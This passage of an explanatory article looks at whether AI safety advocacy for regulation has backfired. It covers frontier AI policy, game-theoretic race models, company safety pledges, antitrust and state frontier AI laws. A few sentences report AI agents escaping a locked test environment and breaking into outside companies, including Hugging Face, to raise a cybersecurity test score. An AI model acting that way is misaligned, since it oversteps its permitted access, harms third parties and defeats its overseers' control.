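# Has AI safety advocacy for regulation been counterproductive? The debate over state AI laws, federal preemption and moratoriums

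## What have AI safety advocates asked governments to do?

AI safety is the field concerned with keeping AI systems from doing serious harm, including by escaping human control. Since 2023, many people in the field have turned to politics. Researchers, nonprofits and a few AI companies have asked governments to make rules for frontier models (the most capable general AI models of their time). Their requests range from making developers publish a safety document to stopping development altogether. Critics, some of whom share the underlying worry about AI, say the campaign has backfired.

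### Who the advocates are

Safety-focused developers are unusual among these advocates because they build the technology they warn about. They train frontier models, say that reducing catastrophic risk is a central purpose, and lobby for rules to that end. The main example is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its model legislation would cover only the largest developers and require them to disclose their safety practices. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS compared nine state, international and industry schemes and put Anthropic's among the two lightest. Anthropic's was also the only one with no security requirements, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

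Policy nonprofits mostly want more than that. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute have organized the best-known public statements, and ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The protest groups PauseAI and Stop AI want frontier development to halt, and they don't regard Anthropic as an ally. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US complained that some safety people still sort AI companies into good guys and bad guys when all of them are running the same race.

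Some legislators support the groups. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote SB 1047, the frontier AI bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024, and a less strict successor that became law. In Britain, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath used *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* to urge his government to lead an international halt.

Campaigners against present-day harms such as algorithmic bias form a separate camp, and some of them have accused safety groups of distracting lawmakers with speculation. Transformer's *The "ethics vs safety" fight misses the real enemy*, an opinion piece by a member of the safety camp, argues in response that both sides supported the European Union's AI Act and the Biden administration's order on AI, and that industry outspent them both. This variety makes it hard to judge the advocacy as a whole. For example, if a hunger strike put voters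 off, that would be little evidence against a disclosure bill.

### 2023: a letter, a hearing and an executive order

On March 22, 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, who now number 31,810, asked all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose it if the labs did not quickly agree to one. The pause got the attention, but the signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, outside audits and liability for harm, and much of what advocates have sought since is on that list.

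On May 16, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that a US or global agency should license the most powerful AI systems, as PBS (2023) reported. His written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023) was a little softer, suggesting "licensing or registration requirements" for models above some threshold of capability, along with internal and external testing before release. A company that must register tells the government what it is doing, while one that needs a license has to wait for permission. According to the law firm Pillsbury, senators who supported the idea of an agency included Republican Lindsey Graham and Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker.

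Two weeks later, a one-sentence statement declared that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no policy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed.

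President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, was the first large federal result. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) told the Commerce Department to require companies developing powerful models to report their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model. Until the department wrote its own definition, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second also had to report. Section 4.2 did not let officials stop a release, so it was much weaker than what Altman had proposed.

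President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*), and replaced it with one titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". When Altman testified before the Senate again in May, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*). The revoked order's 10^26 figure remained in use because state legislators borrowed it for their bills.

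### From expert advice to public pressure

Until then, most advocates had played what they call the inside game, taking jobs at AI companies and in government and advising officials. Transformer credits that approach with the Biden order, the UK's AI Security Institute and parts of the EU AI Act, but notes that the gains proved fragile. Some advocates concluded that they needed voters' support. In 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike. One of them, Michael Trazzi, spent a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, having found a one-day protest too easy to ignore.

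Others in the field thought this was a mistake. The policy writer Anton Leicht warned that a mass movement would end up with crude or unworkable demands, and would tie reasonable organizations to "perceived crackpot protesters". Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, was more hopeful and pointed to Insulate Britain. The public disliked the group's road blockades, but Social Change Lab's research found that the campaign made home insulation a much bigger political issue and helped more moderate groups win policy changes. That is one case from another field, and protests about AI could easily have different results.

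Advocates' public statements grew broader and blunter. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it; 134,015 people have signed. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), released in March, has the backing of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, as well as ControlAI and PauseAI.

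AI companies and their employees then made requests of their own. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to slow or pause frontier development, because AI systems might soon improve themselves without human oversight. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies to score better on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later employees of frontier developers published "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatures by early August, including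 Amodei's.

Shivam explains in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* that the signatories want governments to develop the means to slow AI before they are needed, not to slow it now. Amodei went further in the autumn with proposals for legislation. Some politicians went further still. Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* reports that in September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, and that the British MP Alex Sobel offered a similar one.

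In November, the pseudonymous Ben AI Safety (2026) set out a grassroots plan in *We're Going to Send California 23,552 Calls To Delay Superintelligence* to flood state legislators with phone calls. It aims to turn recommendations to the governor's office into law, including a cap on AI self-improvement and the shutdown of dangerous models. The number of calls comes from a rough model of how much messaging it takes to pass a law in a state of 40 million people, and the target for December 1 was 50 calls.

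### Preemption, with an example

Much of this activity takes place in state capitals, which raises the question of whether Congress should preempt state laws, meaning override them with federal law. Preemption rests on the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law supreme.

Suppose a state gives frontier developers three days to report a serious safety incident to state officials. Congress then passes a law giving them ten days to report to a federal agency. Does the state's rule still apply?

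In express preemption, Congress states in the law which state rules survive. Under floor preemption, for example, Congress might let states set shorter deadlines, so the three-day rule would survive but a neighboring state's thirty-day rule would not. Under ceiling preemption, Congress might forbid states to require a report sooner than federal law does, and the three-day rule would fall. Both kinds are common. Duke University's *Understanding Federal Preemption* (2022) cites federal health-privacy rules as a floor and the cigarette-labeling law as a ceiling.

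Congress may also leave the matter open, and then a court has to decide whether preemption is implied. Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress, set out the routes:

- Field preemption: federal regulation of the subject is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that no room remains for the states. The three-day rule falls even though it contradicts nothing.
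- Impossibility: a company cannot obey both laws. In the example it can, by reporting on day three. If the federal law banned any disclosure before day ten, it could not.
- Obstacle preemption: a company could obey both, but the state rule frustrates what Congress was trying to do, for instance to create one national deadline.

Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace state law, though the Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently. The Court has also found implied preemption when the federal statute had an express preemption clause. So a narrowly worded clause does not guarantee that state laws outside its scope will survive.

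### Three things called a moratorium

A headline about an "AI moratorium" can mean nearly opposite things, depending on who has to stop.

A moratorium on state AI laws restricts legislators. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a version that would have barred states from enforcing most AI-specific laws for ten years. The Senate rejected a weakened version that summer by 99 votes to 1. The moratorium was an unusual attempt at express preemption because, as Bullock (2025) complains in *AI Federalism*, Congress would have put nothing in place of the state laws. AI companies would have carried on as before, with fewer rules.

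A data center moratorium temporarily halts permits for, or construction of, the large facilities where AI models are trained and run. People can want one without being concerned about catastrophic risk, because data centers also use land, power and water. Some safety advocates avoid backing moratoriums for that reason. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that the two sides have trouble agreeing even on the facts about data center water use.

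A pause halts or limits developers' work on more capable models. The 2023 letter called for one and used the word "moratorium" for a pause that governments impose. It is consistent to support such a pause and strongly oppose the ban on state laws, as many advocates do.

### What "counterproductive" would mean

To call the advocacy counterproductive is to claim that AI would be less dangerous, or on a safer course, if the advocates had either kept quiet or asked for something different. Those are two separate comparisons, and critics often switch between them.

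The claim that advocacy backfired is also stronger than the claim that it failed. Trump's repeal of Order 14110 was a failure for the advocates because it put them back roughly where they had started. The order backfired only if it left federal policy more hostile to safety rules than it would otherwise have become. There are also always other possible causes of a policy change. CSIS traces the Trump administration's renewed interest in AI risk to April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. A model like that would probably have alarmed any White House, even without open letters.

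The charge comes in four versions, and they need different evidence.

The advocates may have given governments arguments and powers to use against AI companies. The argument is that officials who are told for three years that a technology belongs in the same category as nuclear war will start treating its makers like arms suppliers. The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* notes that in 2026 the government temporarily blocked new models from Anthropic and OpenAI on national security grounds. This explanation would be stronger if officials relied on the advocates' arguments or on powers the advocates had helped create, and weaker if they used older powers for their own reasons. The evidence from the Biden order is mixed. Its reporting duties came from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, as the Mercatus Center points out. But safety advocates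 supported applying that law to AI developers.

Another version is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules to suit themselves. Large developers can afford compliance staff and small rivals can't, so the advocates may have helped incumbents. Testing this would mean examining who the rules cover, what compliance costs, whether rivals leave the market or never enter it, and lobbying records. OpenAI lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act while publicly calling for regulation, which counts against the theory. Altman is aware of the concern, and said in July 2026 that any slowdown must not "feel like regulatory capture for anyone".

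The advocacy may also have made AI itself more dangerous. Rules might push development toward less careful companies or countries, or make safety staff spend their time on paperwork. During a pause on large training runs, better methods might accumulate unused, so that capabilities jump when it ends. Of the four, this possibility is the hardest to test, because it depends on whether a catastrophe has become more likely. The evidence will mostly be indirect, such as whether work moved after a rule took effect and what safety teams stopped doing. Evidence against it would include dangers that people caught because a law required them to look.

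The last version of the claim is that safety advocacy provoked a political backlash. In August 2025 investors and executives, including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to spend against candidates who oppose its pro-AI agenda. The timing fits a backlash, but companies were already lobbying hard in 2023, when industry and trade associations accounted for two-thirds of European Parliament members' meetings on AI, and they would have had commercial reasons to fight regulation whoever proposed it. To support the claim, a critic would need to show that funders or voters were reacting to the safety campaign in particular, and turning against rules they might otherwise have tolerated. Polls are one possible source of evidence. In Britain, at least, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that the share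 of people who said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in its next survey.

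## Why would safety need regulation and not just careful companies?

Advocates of AI regulation mostly argue that companies face a coordination problem, in which all of them would be better off showing restraint but each loses by showing it alone. If so, even a company run by cautious people will tend to cut corners, and persuading its managers to care more won't help much. Advocates could have avoided the political fight and tried to influence the companies directly if this argument is wrong.

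### A game with two companies

Suppose companies A and B are developing similar models, and each must decide whether to spend six months on safety tests. A company that skips the tests while its rival runs them takes most of the customers. If both skip them, neither gets ahead, and both face a higher risk of an accident that damages the whole industry. The table gives invented yearly profits, with A's listed first.

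| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 10, 10 | 3, 14 |
| A skips | 14, 3 | 6, 6 |

If B tests, A earns 14 by skipping and 10 by testing. If B skips, A earns 6 by skipping and 3 by testing. A earns more by skipping in either case, and so does B. Both therefore skip and earn 6 each, though they would each earn 10 if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in July 2026 Axios used the term for the AI companies' position. A's managers may be sincerely worried about safety and still see that being the only company to test would cost them money and leave B's untested model on the market.

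The government could fine any company that skips testing. Skipping gains a company 4 when its rival tests and 3 when its rival skips, so any fine above 4 makes testing the better choice in both cases. Both companies then test, neither pays the fine, and both earn more than they did before the law. A company could therefore sincerely ask for regulation. The fine must be larger if some offenders escape it. If inspectors catch only half of them, it must exceed 8.

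An agreement can do the same job if the companies can check on each other. Suppose two companies each promise to test for as long as an inspector confirms that the other does, and the inspector needs a year to notice cheating. If both keep the promise, each earns 10 a year. A company that cheats earns 14 in the first year and 6 in each year after that. Cheating therefore earns the same as honesty over two years (20) and less over three (26 against 30), so it is more profitable only if the race ends before the second year does.

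The table covers only the two companies and leaves out the public. If an accident would hurt the public far more than the companies, A and B might both be happy to skip the tests. They would then have no reason to agree to run them, and only the fine would help. People often confuse these two problems: companies can't stop each other from cutting corners, and they don't suffer all the harm that results.

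### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) developed a more detailed version in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, *n* teams race to build a transformative AI, and the first to build it wins everything. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. It then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

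A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, teams differ so much in skill that skimping on safety rarely changes who wins.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/μ. It also loses ε/*n*, because the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*), or total safety if μ is at least *en*.

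More teams and more enmity both mean less safety. The model's formulas give these chances of disaster at full enmity (*e* = 1):

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Halving the enmity would cut the 50% in the top row to zero.

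Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams can take more risks when they know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close behind. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they lower it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field.

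The dangerous knowledge in the model is about capabilities, so this finding doesn't necessarily count against the disclosure laws that safety advocates want. Companies need to know about each other's precautions to keep any agreement. In practice, though, it's hard to disclose precautions without revealing capabilities, since rivals can read a safety test as a sign of how capable an AI system is. The model is also very simplified, with a single winner and no small accidents to learn from.

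Its teams also can't change their payoffs. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that real companies can. They named five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust that the other side will cooperate. The other four each change a number in the two-company game: a bigger reward for cooperating together (raising the 10), a smaller loss from cooperating alone (raising the 3), a smaller gain from exploiting a careful rival (lowering the 14), and a worse result when nobody cooperates (lowering the 6). Their suggestions for bringing these about include joint safety research and outside oversight, so regulation isn't the only option.

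### Do companies behave like this?

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out which severe risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI now "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to check that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Even with these conditions, the clause makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on those of other developers, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it.

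Anthropic's change was bigger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. PC Gamer quotes the new policy as saying that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic has since revised the policy four times, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

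All this fits a prisoner's dilemma, but a company that wants to drop an expensive promise can always blame its competitors. There is also evidence against a strict prisoner's dilemma, in which companies would not pause or delay their work. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and its work on its next-generation model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Anthropic says it has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks.

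Anthropic's founders had bet that competition could improve safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this the "Race to the Top". He tells new recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to let the companies they turned down know why, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argues that market incentives are already strong enough, because customers won't buy a dangerous product (Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*).

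In the two-company game, a reputation for care would have to be worth more than 3 to get one company to test, and more than 4 to get both to test. It may sometimes be worth that much, but customers can't see most of what a safety team does, and the company with the strongest reputation for care still gave up its pause pledge. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that Anthropic has to race toward superintelligence to lead the race to the top, which pushes its rivals to go faster too.

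### From disclosure to a slowdown

Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that AI needed a "testing and auditing regime", but for the next few years Anthropic campaigned for much less. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June 2026 essay that ended this period, attributes this to policymakers' lack of appetite for more and to uncertainty about what form the risks would take. Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy suggested that if rules were written too early, 95% of the compliance effort could go to things that hardly mattered. So the company supported laws that made developers disclose their safety practices and report incidents, hoping the evidence would later help legislators write better ones.

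Amodei thought that time had come after Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding software vulnerabilities. The essay compares frontier models to airplanes and proposes something like the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a model's release. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and protect it against political favoritism.

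None of this would have slowed the research. In their July 28 letter, "Pacing the Frontier", employees asked the government to help develop ways to slow it, but not to use them yet. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the letter started with 1,134 signatures from people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Willison lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, among those who signed. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories argue that no company or country can slow down alone. Signing a letter takes little effort and doesn't prove the claim, but the signatures show that many people inside the companies believe they are in this kind of race.

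On September 3, five sponsors of the frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California called on AI companies to restrain themselves at once, rather than proposing another law. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that the companies would negotiate together and third parties could verify. The restraint would last until progress on safety overtook progress on capabilities. The sponsors still wanted government action, but they expected AI to move faster than legislatures could, so legal penalties would come too late.

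Nine days later, Amodei (2026) endorsed a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two things had changed Amodei's mind. AI systems were speeding up the development of their own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face attack suggested what a more capable swarm of agents might do. Amodei thought the pause others proposed in 2023 had made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. With current models, Amodei argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

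The plan had three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law got in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

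Amodei considered regulation the most effective method because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes this line and attacks the plan as favorable to incumbents.

Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk agreed with the call, while President Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). On September 29 Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord instead. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks on frontier models: the developer's controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. The accord provides for some inspection but no fines, and Trump called it morally binding and said the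 companies should police themselves.

Karpf had already objected to that kind of arrangement in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). Karpf agrees that competition is driving a race to the bottom but doubts that the industry should regulate itself, especially under the guidance of the company that is winning.

On November 30 Amodei returned with an outline for legislation. Its main parts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, would require companies to assess risks before training or internally using an advanced model, pass independent tests and accept embedded evaluators. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. Representative Casar, a sponsor of the bill to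 ban superintelligence, responded that slowing down was not enough. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

### Rivals abroad

American regulators can't fine a Chinese company. According to this objection, if Chinese developers carry on while American ones wait, an American law only moves the dilemma from companies to countries.

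In the race model, if all capabilities are public, the leading team's level of safety equals its lead over the runner-up divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a longer lead can therefore be more careful. Anthropic and OpenAI are close together, so neither has much room for caution. But Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, puts both well ahead of China. A law that bound all the American companies would let them use their shared lead over China for safety instead of for competing with each other.

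The argument therefore depends on how long that lead is. Amodei wants to protect it with tighter controls on chip exports, and thezvi thinks it is even longer than Amodei does. But every month of slowdown uses up some of the lead, so this reasoning supports only a limited slowdown, not an open-ended one, unless China slows as well. The early signs were poor. Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a start on communication but well short of an agreement on the pace of AI development.

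### Antitrust law

The state sponsors' plan has an antitrust problem. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors to restrain trade unreasonably by agreement. Holland & Knight's lawyers explain that courts condemn agreements that do nothing but restrict output, without weighing their benefits, and a joint promise to slow AI development might count as one. Companies would face less legal risk if they did safety research together and each chose its own release dates.

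Almost immediately, on September 18, four consumers brought a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, accusing them of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs relied on press reports and the executives' public statements. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

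Companies have asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called the request "moat-digging." Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Jonathan Kanter, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, also saw no need for an exemption, because the law already permits legitimate cooperation on safety. That may be true of sharing information about threats, but it is much less clear that the law lets companies agree on how fast to develop AI.

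The objection favors a statute over private agreements. If Congress orders every frontier developer to wait 60 days, each company can comply without making an agreement with its rivals.

### Could the courts do it instead?

Liability is another way to impose the fine, by letting people sue when an AI system harms them. Representative Ro Khanna wants both civil liability and criminal penalties, along with a ban on self-improving AI (The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026)). Liability is attractive because officials don't have to know in advance which precautions matter, since the company that would have to pay has a reason to find out.

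Liability works poorly for the disasters that safety advocates fear most. Suppose skipping the tests in the two-company game brings a 1% chance of an accident that costs the public 1,000. The expected harm is 10, and a company that had to pay all of it would run the tests. But a company worth only 100 would go bankrupt after paying that much, so its expected payment is 1, less than the 3 or 4 it gains by skipping the tests. Victims may also be unable to prove which system harmed them, and courts may no longer function after a large enough catastrophe. In his November essay, Amodei asks for regulation on top of existing liability and opposes any rule that would shield companies from lawsuits because they had complied. That seems right, since lawsuits can still deter the smaller harms that a testing law would miss.

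### Is the government up to it?

A regulator has to know enough to tell careful companies from careless ones. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and Lawfare points out that many bills define AI in ways that may not fit the next generation of models. Thezvi suspects that a determined company could game any requirement for risk reports.

Regulation also faces the more ordinary problem of staffing. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposal that would require AI systems to be tested before release by CAISI, a federal AI testing center. CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline, so the requirement would bind them only to the extent that CAISI had the people and tools to keep up. The institute also noted that there are only about five frontier developers, few enough for the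 government to consider assessing them itself.

Government power without much expertise is also dangerous, as Anthropic found in June when federal export controls forced it to suspend two models. The bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July would leave most of the technical work to licensed independent assessors and let the commerce secretary halt development only if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk".

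Some rules also require less expertise from officials than others. An agency needs scientists as good as the developer's own to decide whether a model is safe, but it could enforce a 60-day wait mostly with access to the company's records and a workable definition of which models count. The definition would be the hard part, and companies would have strong reasons to dispute it.

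## What do state laws on frontier AI require, and have they changed anything?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. The three laws are very similar, and all draw heavily on an earlier California bill that failed.

### SB 1047

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million of computing to train, and to modified versions of existing models above a lower threshold. According to CSIS, it targeted harms including mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million and grave threats to public safety.

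No state has since passed a law as demanding as this bill. It would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, required companies that rent out large computing clusters to check who their customers were, and placed legal duties on outside auditors. Experts told CSIS that even staunch supporters of AI safety in Europe would have thought the bill too burdensome at the time.

The shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", was among the most controversial parts. A developer had to be able to shut a model down completely, along with copies and modified versions. A company can do that if the model runs only on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can run a copy that the company can't turn off. Wiener narrowed the duty to copies under the developer's control, but developers of open models still feared being blamed for what strangers did with them.

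The AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, and so did Elon Musk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Supporters argued that companies had already promised most of these precautions and that only a law could make them keep those promises. Opponents replied that the bill would punish developers for other people's misuse and drive companies out of the state.

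Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the tech industry's objections. Both explanations may be true, but Newsom's fits poorly with SB 53, which he signed a year later. That law also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

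### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts what a better law would look like. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, from June 2025, emphasized transparency and proposed third-party evaluations and whistleblower protections.

Wiener's second bill took up many of these ideas, but some were dropped before it became law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut a model down in an emergency. This was all that remained of the kill switch, and the final law doesn't contain it. Legislators also added mandatory audits in July 2025 and removed them before the bill reached Newsom. They dropped a plan that would have partly answered Newsom's objection to SB 1047, under which the attorney general would propose rules for any smaller developers that turned out to be dangerous.

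Early versions of New York's RAISE Act would have required outside evaluations, protected whistleblowers and barred developers from deploying models that posed too high a risk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and in March 2026 New York replaced almost all of its text with wording that closely follows California's law.

Illinois based its law on the same template but kept the audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the first state to require frontier developers to hire independent auditors.

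### The three laws compared

Summaries of these bills are often out of date because the bills changed late. CSIS, for example, gives Illinois a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but the final text sets it at 72 hours. The table follows the statutes' text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A "large" developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue.

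| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; most duties only for large ones | Same | Same |
| Safety framework | Large developers must publish one, follow it and review it yearly | Same | Same, from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
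| Third-party audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle safety risks | None in the act | For staff who handle safety risks, and for any employee who reports a violation |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, except as noted |

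A framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from using its own models internally. The laws don't set a standard for any of these. The Assembly committee explained that SB 53 simply requires developers to say whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company with a thin framework could comply by publishing it and following it.

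Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties. They must report serious incidents, publish basic facts about each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The penalties in the table apply only to large developers.

It isn't always obvious which companies the laws cover. CSIS notes that in May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing goes into training, listed only three models trained with more than 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. Developers rarely publish this figure, so there are probably others. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether outsiders can check which companies they cover.

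Lawyers disagree about how well the laws fit together. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and treats them as a national standard in practice. The table mostly supports the second view. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours and commissions the Illinois audit will meet the strictest reporting and audit rules, though it must still file separately in each state.

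### A serious incident, step by step

All three laws define a "critical safety incident" in nearly the same words. It can be any of these:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
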